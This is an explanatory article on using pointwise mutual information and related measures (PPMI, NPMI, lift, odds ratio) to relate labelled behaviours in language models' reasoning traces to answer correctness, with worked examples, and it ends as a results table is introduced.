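# Pointwise mutual information between reasoning behaviours and correct answers

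## Reasoning traces, behaviour labels and success

Pointwise mutual information (PMI) measures how strongly two events are associated. It compares how often they occur together with how often they would do so if they were unrelated. Researchers use it to study how language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, reason. One event is that a certain behaviour, such as checking a result, appears in a model's written reasoning, and the other is that the model's final answer is correct. A positive score means that correct answers are more common than usual when the behaviour appears, and a negative score means that they are less common.

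A reasoning trace is the text a model writes between receiving a problem and giving its final answer. A trace may be a few lines or many pages, and developers now train "thinking" models specifically to write long ones. Studies of traces examine what models write when they reason, which may not match how they computed the answer.

### Why a correct answer is not enough

The usual way to grade a model is by accuracy, the share of its final answers that are correct. Nyandwi, Mathur and colleagues (2026), in *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive*, point out that accuracy doesn't show which behaviours a model used or which failures it ran into along the way.

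Correct answers often come with faulty reasoning. In *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026) collected 237 solutions by three leading models to 79 physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard test questions. They labelled whether each answer was right and, separately, where the first false step came. Of the 154 solutions with a correct answer, 24 (about 16%) contained a reasoning error, counting any false claim as an error whether or not the answer depended on it. *Right Is Not Enough* (2025) reports a much worse result for olympiad mathematics, where human checkers found sound reasoning behind only 49.6% of 117 correct answers. The two studies used different models, problems and standards, so their figures are hard to compare, but in both, checking only the final answers would have missed many reasoning errors.

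Correctness still carries a lot of information about the reasoning. *Reasoning Jury* (2026) used a panel of models to flag defects in traces by one model, nemotron-3-super, on the 2026 AIME, a mathematics competition. Traces with wrong answers averaged 4.86 defects, of which the panel judged 2.31 fatal. Traces with correct answers averaged 0.99 defects, 0.17 of them fatal.

*GRACE* (2026) studied problems where the model has to reason from a supplied text, and found that 49.5% of the traces with at least one unfaithful step still reached the correct answer. In one example, the model used memorised knowledge that happened to match the correct answer. In another, it partly identified the fault and adjusted its conclusion. An accuracy score counts both as correct, so telling them apart requires reading the traces and labelling what happens in them.

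### Labelling a trace

In this literature, a behaviour is a labelled kind of reasoning move or property in a trace. Researchers have not agreed on one list. An early scheme, in *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners* (2025), has four behaviours: verification, backtracking, subgoal setting and backward chaining (working back from the desired result). Nyandwi and colleagues use nine. *Cognitive Foundations for Reasoning and Their Manifestation in LLMs* (Li, Kargupta and colleagues, 2025) uses 28 "cognitive elements" taken from research on human thinking. Some of these, such as logical coherence, are properties of the reasoning as a whole more than moves within it.

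Among the labelled elements, Li and colleagues define verification as checking steps or conclusions against set criteria, backtracking as returning to earlier reasoning after detecting an error, and decomposition as dividing a problem into parts and combining the solutions.

In this invented example, the problem is to count the whole numbers from 1 to 100 that are divisible by 3 or by 5 but not by both. A model writes the six steps below and correctly answers 41.

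| Step | Text of the trace | Label |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Count the multiples of 3, count the multiples of 5, then deal with the numbers that are both. | Decomposition |
| 2 | There are 33 multiples of 3 and 20 multiples of 5, which makes 53. | None of the three |
| 3 | Six numbers are multiples of 15, so subtract 6 and get 47. | None of the three |
| 4 | No, that still leaves each multiple of 15 in the count once. Go back to 53 and subtract 12. | Backtracking |
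| 5 | 53 − 12 = 41. | None of the three |
| 6 | Test the method on 1 to 15. It gives 5 + 3 − 2 = 6, and the numbers are 3, 5, 6, 9, 10 and 12, so six. | Verification |

Step 4 is hard to label because its first sentence checks a result and its second abandons it. *Apriel-Reasoner* (2026) assigns each step to exactly one class. It limits verification to the check itself and classes a step that discovers a failure and then changes course as backtracking. *Understanding Reasoning in Thinking Language Models via Steering Vectors* (2025) instead uses a prompt that requires a sentence to be split if it contains more than one behaviour. Li and colleagues annotate every element separately, so the same stretch of text can count as both verification and backtracking. This trace contains verification under all of these rules because step 6 is a check under each of them. Without step 6, it would contain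 verification under only some of them.

Definitions also vary in breadth. In the four-behaviour scheme, as *Your thoughts tell who you are* (2025) describes it, a model backtracks when it goes back to explore an alternative, even if nothing has gone wrong. Li and colleagues tie the label to a detected error. Two studies that report on "backtracking" may therefore be counting somewhat different things.

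People could do this labelling by hand, but not at the scale of the larger studies. Li and colleagues have about 192,000 traces and 28 elements, or more than five million decisions. They use an LLM judge, a large language model (LLM) that researchers use to label behaviours or grade answers. The judge receives written definitions, some worked examples and the trace, and it returns the labels. In their study the judge is OpenAI's GPT-4.1, which marks the exact characters where each labelled passage, or span, begins and ends. Earlier, while the team was developing the instructions, two human annotators scored a pilot set of human reasoning, and the team kept the lower of the two scores as the reference.

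*Routes of Reasoning* (2026) divides each trace into sentences or clauses. GPT-5.5 gives each segment one of six labels, with the full trace as context. The median segment is 16 tokens long (tokens are the words and word fragments that models read and write), so even a modest trace yields dozens of labels. Judge models make mistakes, which affect whatever researchers compute from the labels.

### From spans to one entry per trace

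Calculating PMI requires a yes-or-no label for whether a behaviour is present in a trace, which is coarser than a span label showing where it occurs. Li and colleagues derive this label from a presence rubric. For each element, the judge returns the spans and a score: 0 if the element is absent, 1 if it is partially present and 2 if it is present. Only a 2 counts as "clearly present" and becomes a yes, while 0 and 1 become a no.

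The invented trace above would presumably score 2 on all three behaviours. Suppose a second trace on the same problem stops at 47 and adds that this looks about right. A judge might give its verification a 1, since the model hints at a check but doesn't carry one out. The trace then goes into the data as "verification absent, answer incorrect". A third trace that computes 41 directly, without any check, scores 0 and goes in as "verification absent, answer correct".

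After this conversion, a trace with one check gets the same entry as a trace with twenty, whether or not the checks caught any mistakes. *Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought* (2026) keeps more information by having its judge count the verification steps and the instances of backtracking in each trace. *Critique-GRPO* (2025) counts each behaviour at most once per response. Nyandwi and colleagues skip the rubric and have their judge, GPT-4o, directly return a yes or a no for each behaviour.

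Yes-or-no labels are the natural form for PMI because it concerns events that either happen or do not. Counts and rubric scores would both need a cut-off first, and where to set it is a choice. If a rubric score of 1 were enough, the second trace above would move to "verification present", and every score calculated from the entries could change.

The other half of each entry is success, meaning that the final answer was judged correct. Li and colleagues again use GPT-4.1 as the judge, which compares each response with a reference. If a problem has a checkable answer, that is the reference. For open-ended problems, such as designing something or weighing up a dilemma, the reference is a response by another model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, so "correct" there means something like "compares well with Claude's response". Success does not require valid reasoning, so all 24 of the flawed physics solutions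 with correct answers would count as successes.

### The two-by-two table

Each trace is labelled yes or no for the behaviour and yes or no for success, so it falls into one of four cells in a table. The table below is an example for verification, using an invented set of 1,000 traces.

| | Answer correct | Answer incorrect | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verification present | 300 | 100 | 400 |
| Verification absent | 300 | 300 | 600 |
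| Total | 600 | 400 | 1,000 |

PMI and its variants can all be calculated from these four counts. So can Behavioral Lift, which Nyandwi and colleagues use and which is accuracy when the behaviour is present minus accuracy when it is absent. Each behaviour has its own table, which researchers can build from all their traces or a subset. Li and colleagues, for instance, calculate the association between an element and success separately for each type of problem.

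Researchers put two questions to a table like this:

1. Does the behaviour go with success? In the example it does. Of the traces with verification, 75% are correct (300 of 400), against 50% of the traces without it and 60% overall.
2. How often do models show the behaviour? This is its prevalence, the share of traces in which it is present. In the example it is 40%.

How often a behaviour appears can change without changing how strongly it is associated with correct answers. Suppose that only 40 of the 1,000 traces contained verification, that 30 of those were correct, and that half of the remaining 960 were correct. Accuracy with and without verification would still be 75% and 50%, but verification would appear in 4% of traces instead of 40%. A behaviour can also appear in nearly every trace and hardly distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

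Nyandwi and colleagues built their study around this separation. They worry that training for reasoning can make traces look more deliberate without making the behaviours most tied to correct answers more common. A model may hedge more because it is confused, or correct itself more because it made more mistakes, and both changes would look like progress if only prevalence were measured. A strong association doesn't show how often models use a behaviour, or whether the behaviour causes correct answers. The four counts are the same whether verification produced the extra correct answers or merely tended to appear where the model was already doing well.

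### PMI and information gain computed from model probabilities

*MITS* (Li, Shi and colleagues, 2025) introduces Mutual Information Tree Search, a method for choosing between reasoning paths while a model is still working on a question. It scores a path S for a question q by log[p(S | q) / p(S)]. This is the PMI between the question and the path, and it doesn't depend on whether the answer is correct. Each probability is the product of the probabilities a language model assigns to the path's tokens, with the question in view for p(S | q) and without it for p(S). A path scores high if the question makes it much more likely, so a generic path that would suit almost any question scores low. At each step, the search keeps the best-scoring paths and extends them.

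Information-gain methods estimate how much each reasoning step helps predict the answer. Ton, Taufiq and Liu (2024), in *Understanding Chain-of-Thought in LLMs through Information Theory*, train a second "supervisor" model to predict the correct answer from the reasoning so far. They measure a step's gain as the drop in the supervisor's prediction error when that step is added to its input. *Measuring Reasoning Utility in LLMs via Conditional Entropy Reduction* (2025) tracks the fall in uncertainty about the answer from step to step. Halder, Zhang and Dutta, in *Interpreting Chain-of-thought Reasoning via Partial Information Decomposition*, divide the information that two consecutive steps carry about the target into information unique to one step, information shared by both, and information available only from the two steps together.

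Such measures need care, since a model can become more certain of its answer without getting closer to the right one. *The Stepwise Informativeness Assumption* (2026) proves this with a small example. A model starts evenly split between a right and a wrong answer, and its first step moves it to 90% confidence in one or the other, with equal chance. Its uncertainty always falls, but the log probability of the right answer changes by about −0.51 on average. None of these methods labels behaviours or counts the traces that contain them. They score a particular path or step, while the PMI between verification and success is calculated over a whole collection of traces.

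## How PMI, PPMI and NPMI are computed from counts of traces

Three proportions from the two-by-two table are enough to calculate the PMI between a behaviour and success. P(b) is the behaviour's prevalence, P(success) is the overall accuracy, and P(b, success) is the share of traces with both the behaviour and a correct answer. PMI combines them as follows:

PMI(b, success) = log [ P(b, success) / (P(b) × P(success)) ]

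The product in the denominator is the share of traces that would have both the behaviour and a correct answer if the two were unrelated. If the actual share equals this product, PMI is zero.

This example uses an invented set of 1,000 traces, 600 of them correct, and two behaviours. Behaviour A is common and tends to occur with correct answers, while behaviour B is rarer and tends to occur with wrong ones.

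| | Traces | Correct | Incorrect | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A present | 500 | 360 | 140 | 72% |
| A absent | 500 | 240 | 260 | 48% |
| B present | 100 | 40 | 60 | 40% |
| B absent | 900 | 560 | 340 | 62.2% |

If A had nothing to do with success, about 60% of the 500 traces that contain it, or 300, would be correct. The actual number is 360, which is 1.2 times as many, so the PMI is the natural logarithm of 1.2, or 0.182. For B, the expected number is 60 and the actual number is 40, so the ratio is 0.667 and the PMI is −0.405.

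There is a simpler way to write the formula. The share of traces with both the behaviour and a correct answer equals P(b) × P(success | b), where P(success | b) is the accuracy among traces that contain the behaviour. P(b) then cancels, which leaves:

PMI(b, success) = log [ P(success | b) / P(success) ]

For A this is log(0.72 / 0.60), which is again 0.182. So PMI compares accuracy among traces that contain a behaviour with accuracy over all traces.

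PMI can also be written as log [ P(b | success) / P(b) ]. A appears in 60% of the correct traces (360 of 600) and in 50% of all traces, and 0.60 / 0.50 is also 1.2. PMI is symmetric, so the same number describes how much more accurate traces with A are than traces overall and how much more common A is among correct traces than among all traces.

### From word pairs to traces

The formula comes from information theory, where Robert Fano called it "mutual information" in 1961. That term now usually means the average of PMI over every combination of outcomes, weighted by how often each occurs. Behaviour A has four combinations (present or absent, correct or incorrect), and their weighted average is 0.030 nats. The PMI of 0.182 is for only one of them, in which the behaviour is present and the answer is correct.

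In 1990, Church and Hanks applied Fano's formula to words in *Word Association Norms, Mutual Information, and Lexicography*. Psychologists had measured word associations by asking people, and their most influential study had a few thousand people write down a word in response to each of 200 others. Church and Hanks estimated associations for tens of thousands of words by counting words in large bodies of text.

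Church and Hanks use the phrase "set off" as an example. In about 44 million words of 1988 news text, "set" occurs 13,046 times and "off" 20,693 times. If the words were scattered at random, "off" would directly follow "set" about six times. Church and Hanks found "off" within a few words after "set" 463 times, which is about 76 times the number expected by chance, and the base-2 logarithm of 76 is 6.2.

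For reasoning traces, researchers do the same calculation with traces in place of positions in a text, and a behaviour and success in place of two words. The scores are much smaller because success is usually common. Any particular word is rare, so a pair of words can easily occur together dozens of times more often than chance predicts. But in a set with 60% accuracy, traces with a given behaviour can be at most 100% correct, which is only 1.67 times the overall rate. As a very rough rule, Church and Hanks found word pairs interesting if they scored above 3. A behaviour could only reach 3 on their scale if overall accuracy were 12.5% or lower, so their rule can't be used to judge which associations are strong in reasoning traces.

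Counting traces is also simpler than counting word pairs. Church and Hanks kept track of word order, so their score for "doctors" followed by "nurses" (99 cases) differed from their score for the reverse (10 cases). They could also count the same word in more than one pair, so a sentence with one "prohibited" and two later uses of "from" counted as two pairs. Each trace enters the two-by-two table exactly once, so the number of correct traces with a behaviour cannot exceed the number of traces with the behaviour or the number of correct traces. The limits on PMI derived below depend on this.

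### The base of the logarithm

Church and Hanks used base-2 logarithms, which give PMI in bits. Natural logarithms give it in nats, and one nat is about 1.44 bits. Behaviour A scores 0.182 nats (0.263 bits), and B scores −0.405 nats (−0.585 bits). The base doesn't change the sign of a score, the ranking of behaviours or the ratio between two scores. But comparing scores from two studies requires the same unit, because 0.26 in one and 0.18 in the other may be the same result. PMI values in the worked example are in nats.

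Raising the logarithm's base to the power of the score gives back the ratio of accuracies. For A, e^0.182 and 2^0.263 both equal 1.2.

### PPMI and what it hides

Positive PMI, or PPMI, replaces every negative score with zero:

PPMI = max(PMI, 0)

A keeps its score of 0.182, while B goes from −0.405 to 0.

The practice comes from research on words, where negative scores can be unreliable. Church and Hanks give the example of two words that each occur ten times per million. By chance, the pair would have a probability of one in ten billion, but a text of about ten million words is too short to measure probabilities below about one in ten million reliably. If the pair never appears, the words may occur together less often than chance, or the text may just be too short. The formula still gives every unseen pair a score of minus infinity, because the logarithm falls without limit as its argument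 approaches zero.

In *Why So Down?*, Salle and Villavicencio (2019) sampled 100,000 word pairs and found that 41.7% never occurred together, and only about 11% had a negative score above the minimum. They then built numerical representations of words from PMI scores, with and without the negative range, and tested them on tasks such as judging similarity of meaning and tagging parts of speech. The PPMI version, which sets negative scores to zero, did almost as well as the versions that kept them. Negative scores carried some information, mostly about grammar, but positive scores carried most of the information useful for the tasks.

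Those reasons for clipping mostly disappear with traces. Chance predicts 60 correct traces with behaviour B, not some tiny fraction of one. The actual count is 40, a shortfall that chance alone would rarely produce in a sample of this size. B's negative score is a usable measurement. (With very rare behaviours the old problem comes back.)

PPMI replaces B's negative PMI with 0, which hides the fact that traces with B are correct less often (40%) than traces without it (62%). Someone trying to find out where a model goes wrong would want to know that. B would also have a PPMI of 0 if 60 of its 100 traces were correct, in which case it would have no association with success, or if none of them were correct. A table of PPMI values can show which behaviours go with correct answers, but it can't separate the behaviours that go with wrong answers from the irrelevant ones.

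Clipping also raises averages. The mean PMI of A and B is −0.112, while their mean PPMI is 0.091. Li and colleagues use PPMI to measure the association between each cognitive element and success, and they average it over all 28 elements to compare types of problem. This average can't be negative, no matter how many elements are associated with failure. They use NPMI instead for their "reasoning topologies", which are graphs of the order in which elements follow one another. NPMI keeps negative scores, and on algorithmic problems backtracking has an NPMI of −0.173 with success.

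Infinite scores can be avoided without losing the information about B. Salle and Villavicencio tried a lower cut-off, replacing only scores below −2, which would leave B at −0.405. Another option is to calculate PPMI with failure as the second event. Of the traces with B, 60% are incorrect, against 40% overall, so the PMI between B and failure is log(0.60 / 0.40), or 0.405. B's scores with success and failure differ only in sign, but this is a coincidence of the numbers. For A, the PMI is 0.182 with success and −0.357 with failure.

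### NPMI

PMI has no fixed maximum. Gerlof Bouma introduced normalised PMI, or NPMI, in 2009 for finding collocations, which are words that habitually go together. Role and Nadif, in *Handling the Impact of Low Frequency Events on Co-occurrence Based Measures*, explain the reasoning behind it. Suppose two events only ever occur together. Their individual probabilities and their joint probability are then all the same number, and the PMI formula reduces to minus the logarithm of that number. Dividing PMI by this quantity gives a score of exactly 1 for a perfect match:

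NPMI(b, success) = PMI(b, success) / −log P(b, success)

For A, the joint probability is 360 / 1,000, or 0.36, and −log 0.36 is 1.022. NPMI is 0.182 / 1.022, or 0.178. For B, the joint probability is 0.04 and −log 0.04 is 3.219, so NPMI is −0.405 / 3.219, or −0.126. Changing the logarithm's base multiplies the numerator and denominator by the same factor, so NPMI is the same in bits and nats.

NPMI has three reference values:

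- It is 1 if every correct trace contains the behaviour and no incorrect trace does. This is only possible if the behaviour's prevalence equals the overall accuracy.
- It is 0 if the behaviour and success are unrelated.
- It approaches −1 as the share of traces with both the behaviour and a correct answer approaches zero. If there are none at all, PMI is minus infinity and researchers set NPMI to −1.

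Normalising changes which of the two example behaviours looks more strongly associated with the outcome. B's PMI is more than twice as far from zero as A's, but its NPMI is closer to zero. B and success occur together in only 4% of traces, so normalising divides B's PMI by 3.2 and A's by about 1.

Normalising made less difference to the word pairs that Role and Nadif examined. A rare French pair meaning "basidiomycota" and "mushroom" had a PMI of 13.66 bits, and a more frequent pair meaning "song" and "single" had 10.61. Their NPMI scores were 0.92 and 0.91, so the rare pair still came first. Over about 71,000 pairs, NPMI gave nearly the same ranking as PMI. The two example pairs were both very rare, so their divisors (about 14.7 and 11.6 bits) were fairly similar. Reasoning behaviours occur in anywhere from a few percent to nearly 100% of traces, so their divisors vary much more, and PMI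 and NPMI can rank them quite differently.

Normalising PMI means the score no longer translates directly into a ratio of accuracies. A PMI of 0.182 nats always means that accuracy among traces with the behaviour is 1.2 times the overall rate. An NPMI of 0.178 could correspond to many different ratios, and recovering the right one requires the joint probability. Salle and Villavicencio found a related problem with words, where NPMI did worse than plain PPMI on nearly all the tasks about meaning. They attributed this to the loss of scale among the positive scores.

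In Role and Nadif's paper, "PPMI" stands for a different measure, the ratio inside PMI multiplied by the joint probability. For A this would be 1.2 × 0.36, or 0.432. This measure ranges from 0 to 1 and is not 0 for unrelated events.

### Accuracy difference, odds ratio and two meanings of "lift"

The table sets the PMI family beside three other measures for behaviours A and B.

| Measure | A | B | If unrelated | Question it answers |
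|---|---|---|---|---|
| PMI (nats) | 0.182 | −0.405 | 0 | How does accuracy with the behaviour compare with overall accuracy, as the log of a ratio? |
| PPMI (nats) | 0.182 | 0 | 0 | The same, but only for behaviours that go with success |
| NPMI | 0.178 | −0.126 | 0 | How large is PMI relative to a perfect match with the same joint probability? |
| Data-mining lift | 1.20 | 0.67 | 1 | How many times the overall accuracy is the accuracy with the behaviour? |
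| Accuracy difference | 0.24 | −0.22 | 0 | How many points separate accuracy with and without the behaviour? |
| Odds ratio | 2.79 | 0.40 | 1 | How many times higher are the odds of success with the behaviour than without it? |

The accuracy difference is the easiest measure to interpret. Among traces with A, 72% are correct, compared with 48% of traces without it, a difference of 24 percentage points. Nyandwi and colleagues call this Behavioral Lift.

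PMI uses a different baseline. It compares traces that contain the behaviour with all traces, including the ones that contain it. The more common a behaviour is, the more it is being compared with itself. The exact relation is:

P(success | b) − P(success) = (1 − P(b)) × accuracy difference

A appears in half the traces, so accuracy with A is 12 points above the overall accuracy, which is half the 24-point gap. If a behaviour had the same gap and the same overall accuracy of 60% but appeared in 90% of traces, accuracy with it would be only 2.4 points above the overall accuracy, and its PMI would be 0.039 instead of 0.182.

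Unlike PMI, the accuracy difference changes when behaviour and success swap roles. For A, it changes from 0.24 to 0.25, which is the share of correct traces that contain A (60%) minus the share of incorrect traces that do (35%). For B, the change is much larger, from −0.22 to −0.08.

The odds ratio compares odds instead of probabilities. The odds of success are the number of correct traces divided by the number of incorrect ones. With A they are 360 / 140, or 2.57, and without A they are 240 / 260, or 0.92, so the odds ratio is 2.79. Traces with A are correct only 1.5 times as often as traces without it, because the accuracies are 0.72 and 0.48. The gap between an odds ratio and a ratio of accuracies gets large when success is common.

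"Lift" has an older meaning in data mining. *Standardizing Interestingness Measures for Association Rules* (Shaikh, McNicholas and colleagues, 2013) defines the lift of a rule such as "customers who buy bread also buy butter" as the probability of buying both, divided by the product of the probabilities of buying each. This is the ratio inside the PMI formula, with shopping baskets in place of traces, so PMI is the logarithm of lift.

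Behaviour A therefore has a lift of 1.2 in the data-mining sense and a Behavioral Lift of 0.24. A behaviour unrelated to correctness would have a lift of 1 and a Behavioral Lift of 0. In data mining, a reported lift of 0.67 means that two things occur together less often than chance predicts, but as a Behavioral Lift it would be a very large positive gap.

### The ceilings on PMI and NPMI

The ceiling is the highest score a behaviour could reach given its prevalence and the overall accuracy. It follows from the fact that each trace counts once. The traces that have both the behaviour and a correct answer are a subset of the traces with the behaviour, and also a subset of the correct traces. Their share can't exceed the smaller of the two proportions:

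P(b, success) ≤ min( P(b), P(success) )

Dividing both sides by P(b) × P(success) cancels the smaller proportion on the right and leaves the larger one underneath. Taking logarithms then gives:

PMI ≤ −log max( P(b), P(success) )

Without the logarithm, the same bound is 1 / max( P(b), P(success) ), which is the upper limit on lift in data mining. McNicholas, Murphy and O'Regan (2008) used this limit to rescale lift scores in *Standardising the lift of an association rule*.

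A behaviour that is rarer than success reaches its ceiling if every trace containing it is correct. In the example, 60% of traces are correct, so both A and B have a ceiling of −log 0.60, or 0.511. A behaviour that is more common than success must appear in some incorrect traces, so it reaches its ceiling if every correct trace contains it. That ceiling depends on the behaviour's own prevalence. At 90% prevalence it is −log 0.90, or 0.105.

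For NPMI, it helps to rewrite the formula:

NPMI = log( P(b) × P(success) ) / log P(b, success) − 1

With prevalence and accuracy fixed, the numerator of the fraction is a fixed negative number. As the joint probability rises, the denominator gets closer to zero from below, so the fraction grows. NPMI is therefore highest when the joint probability is at its maximum, which is the smaller of the two proportions. Putting that into the formula gives:

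NPMI ≤ log max( P(b), P(success) ) / log min( P(b), P(success) )

The next table lists the ceilings for behaviours of different prevalence when overall accuracy is 60%, with the largest possible accuracy difference for comparison.

| Prevalence | Highest PMI (nats) | Highest NPMI | Largest accuracy difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.511 | 0.222 | 0.44 |
| 50% | 0.511 | 0.737 | 0.80 |
| 60% | 0.511 | 1.000 | 1.00 |
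| 90% | 0.105 | 0.206 | 0.67 |
| 98% | 0.020 | 0.040 | 0.61 |

In the row for 90%, 900 of the 1,000 traces contain the behaviour, and all 600 correct answers are among them. Accuracy is 67% with the behaviour and zero without it, a difference of 0.67. Despite this very strong association, PMI is only 0.105, lower than behaviour A's 0.182, because accuracy with the behaviour is not much higher than the overall accuracy of 60%. NPMI is 0.206, slightly above A's 0.178.

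NPMI does not solve the problem, even though it ranges from −1 to 1, because only behaviours about as common as correct answers can span the full range. A behaviour in 10% of traces could be followed by a correct answer every time and still score only 0.222, which a reader who takes 1 as the top of the scale would call a weak association.

Prevalence limits every measure in the table, including the accuracy difference in the last column. For very common behaviours, however, the limits on the accuracy difference are much looser than those on PMI. At 98% prevalence, the accuracy difference can still reach 0.61, while PMI must stay close to zero.

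A common behaviour also limits how low PMI and NPMI can go. If 90% of traces contain a behaviour and 60% are correct, the two groups must overlap in at least 50% of traces. PMI then can't go below log(0.50 / 0.54), or −0.077, and NPMI can't go below −0.111. The PMI of this behaviour must therefore be between −0.077 and 0.105. For a rare behaviour such as B, PMI has no lower limit.

### Comparing scores between behaviours and problem sets

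Two behaviours with the same PMI can be at very different distances from their highest possible values. Shaikh and colleagues give an example of two rules that both have a lift of 1.95, where the highest possible lift is 2 for one and 10 for the other. They also took about 90,000 rules from Belgian road accident records, looking only at common combinations of factors, and found that many rules with a lift close to 1 were near the top of their possible range. In trace data, this problem most affects behaviours that appear in almost every trace. Logical coherence is among the most frequent elements in every model that Li and colleagues studied. If nearly all the traces contain an element, its PMI will be close to zero even if the few traces without it mostly fail.

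A behaviour's PMI can also change when only its frequency changes. In the earlier verification example, the accuracy difference is 0.25 whether verification appears in 40% or 4% of traces, but PMI is 0.223 at 40% and 0.386 at 4%. A researcher who ranked two models by PMI might conclude that verification matters more in the model that rarely uses it.

Accuracy has a similar effect. Suppose a researcher removes half of the example's incorrect traces with A and half of those without it. The set now has 800 traces and an accuracy of 75%. Traces with A are 84% correct (360 of 430) and traces without it are 65% correct (240 of 370). The PMI of A falls from 0.182 to 0.110, and its accuracy difference from 0.24 to 0.19. The odds ratio is still 2.79, because halving both counts of incorrect traces doesn't change the ratio between them.

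Differences in accuracy can affect PPMI comparisons between easy and hard problems. Li and colleagues compare scores between groups of problem types. Average accuracy was 62.4% on well-structured problems, which have clear goals and known methods of solution, 51.7% on intermediate types, and 57.5% on ill-structured problems such as dilemmas. For an element no more common than success, those accuracies imply maximum scores of roughly 0.47, 0.66 and 0.55 nats, respectively. An element that guaranteed a correct answer would score about 40% higher on the intermediate problems than on the well-structured ones, simply because correct answers were less common there. Accuracy could therefore account for part of a difference in PPMI between the groups, though a difference much larger than this would need another explanation.

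One possible remedy is to rescale each score by its own limits. McNicholas and colleagues did this for lift by subtracting its lowest possible value and dividing by its possible range. Shaikh and colleagues' two rules then score 0.975 and 0.195 instead of 1.95 each. For behaviour A, lift can range from 0.33 to 1.67, so its value of 1.2 becomes 0.65. For B, the range is 0 to 1.67, so 0.67 becomes 0.40. However, the rescaled score of an unrelated behaviour depends on how common the behaviour is. It would be 0.50 for one as common as A and 0.60 for one as common as B, so a score of 0.55 would indicate a positive association in the first case and a negative one in the second.

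The odds ratio (OR) has a fixed neutral point of 1 and stays the same if researchers change only the proportion of traces with the behaviour or only the proportion of correct ones, as in the verification example and the thinned-out set above. But it becomes infinite if either of the two cells it divides by is empty, for example when no trace succeeds without the behaviour. Yule's Q, which Shaikh and colleagues also examine, converts the odds ratio into a score between −1 and 1 using the formula (OR − 1)/(OR + 1). Behaviour A scores 0.47 and B scores −0.42. The behaviour with 90% prevalence that accompanied every correct answer scores 1, although its PMI was only 0.105.

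Real problem sets seldom differ as neatly as a set with half its errors removed. The odds ratio for a behaviour may well differ between easy and hard problems, but only if the association between the behaviour and success differs, since a change in prevalence or accuracy alone doesn't affect it. A reader can't interpret a difference between two PMI or NPMI scores well without knowing both the prevalence and the accuracy.

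## Whether models use the behaviours that help

Some researchers conclude from trace data that models neglect the behaviours that would help them. In an earlier version of their paper, Li and colleagues reported "systematic gaps between frequently used behaviors and those that actually drive success". The argument for this conclusion has four steps:

1. Some behaviours are associated with success.
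2. If a behaviour is associated with success, it helps models reach correct answers.
3. Models show these behaviours less often than behaviours with weaker associations.
4. So models under-use what helps.

The associations are real, but it is much harder to conclude from them that models would do better if they used these behaviours more.

### Evidence that behaviours go with success

*Schoenfeld's Anatomy of Mathematical Reasoning by Language Models* (2025) divides traces into episodes such as reading, verifying and answering. It uses 500 traces from five open models to predict whether each answer is correct. Traces with correct answers moved more often from reading to verifying and from answering to verifying, so they had more checks near the beginning and end. The best predictors of success were related to how a model resolved its exploration, so a label that records only whether the model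 explored would miss much of what predicts success.

Li and colleagues find that the association varies with the type of problem. Averaged over all 28 elements, PPMI was 0.091 on three well-structured types (algorithmic, story and rule-using problems), 0.298 on the intermediate types and 0.217 on the ill-structured ones. The intermediate score is more than three times the well-structured one, so the roughly 40% difference in their maximum possible scores can't explain most of the gap.

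### Why an association may not mean help

Some of the text in a trace may not contribute to the answer. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons* (2026) describes a 2025 paper from Northeastern University and the University of California, Berkeley, on leading open reasoning models. The paper found that between 30% and 60% of the models' thinking steps had "minimal causal impact" on their answers to mathematics questions. Such a step could appear in nearly every correct trace without having helped.

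Another problem is that the labels describe different kinds of things. Self-correction is something a model does, and one can at least imagine asking for more of it. Confidence calibration, which Nyandwi and colleagues define as a match between the model's expressed certainty and the strength of its reasoning, is closer to an assessment of the whole trace. A trace with weak reasoning, expressed uncertainty and a wrong answer should also count as well calibrated. But in their text-only data the judge, which could see the correct answer, gave the label to 84.7% of correct traces and only 0.6% of incorrect ones.

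The confidence calibration label carries some information beyond correctness. It appears in 95.9% of traces with sound reasoning but in only 3.4% of lucky guesses, where the answer is correct but the reasoning is not. This makes it a measure of how well the reasoning went. Saying that models under-use confidence calibration is therefore close to saying that they often reason badly, which is true but doesn't help anyone decide what to change.

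Traces from models that take images show the same difference between doing something and doing it well. Traces that mentioned concrete details of the image reached the correct answer slightly less often than traces that did not (52.6% against 55.9%). Traces that described the image accurately reached the correct answer 87.8% of the time, against 26.9% for the rest.

### A mismatch that comes from arithmetic

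A very common behaviour cannot have a high PMI. If the most prevalent behaviours have low PMI, part of that pattern would therefore appear whatever the models did, and is not evidence that they under-use the behaviours that help. In the earlier version of their paper, Li and colleagues found backtracking in more than 80% of every model's traces, so its PMI could not exceed 0.223. A behaviour less common than success could reach about 0.55 on ill-structured problems.

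The effect also occurs for behaviours that aren't near their ceiling. If several behaviours had the same accuracy difference of 20 points, in data with 60% accuracy overall, a behaviour found in 5% of traces would have a PMI of 0.275 and a behaviour found in 95% would have a PMI of 0.017. Ranking them by PMI would reverse their ranking by prevalence.

In a smaller set of problems that both people and models solved, Li and colleagues found that model traces contained 26% fewer elements on ill-structured problems than on well-structured ones, after adjusting for length. Elements are thus rarer where their PPMI is higher, as they would be if models under-used them. But rarity by itself raises PMI. Human traces also contained 41% fewer elements on ill-structured problems, a larger drop than the models', so a drop alone is poor evidence that models are neglecting helpful behaviours. Better evidence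 is that people tracked their goals and the limits of their knowledge more on ill-structured problems, while models did both less.

We should expect common behaviours to have low PMI, because few traces are left to add them to. Suppose that a behaviour caused the whole accuracy difference and worked equally well everywhere. If every trace contained it, overall accuracy would rise to that of the traces that already do, and PMI is the logarithm of the ratio of the new accuracy to the old. For the invented behaviour in 95% of traces, the gain would be one percentage point. PMI therefore already reflects how often models use a behaviour, so treating high PMI and low prevalence as evidence that models neglect it counts its rarity twice.

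The accuracy difference is a better test because it doesn't shrink automatically as a behaviour becomes more common. If rare behaviours had larger accuracy differences than common ones, this would be a finding about the traces rather than a product of the formula.

### What reasoning training adds

Nyandwi and colleagues apply this test, which they call Behavioral Lift. They collected 15,282 traces from 15 open models with 3 to 9 billion parameters. Eight are thinking models and six are instruct models, which developers train to follow instructions without long reasoning. The last is a base model that has had neither kind of training. Three of the six benchmarks are text-only and cover logic (LogiQA2), mathematics (MATH-500) and specialist knowledge (MMLU-Pro). The other three, VisualPuzzles, MathVista and MMMU, use images.

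The table gives the results for four of the nine behaviours. Prevalence is the range over the six benchmarks, and Lift is in percentage points.

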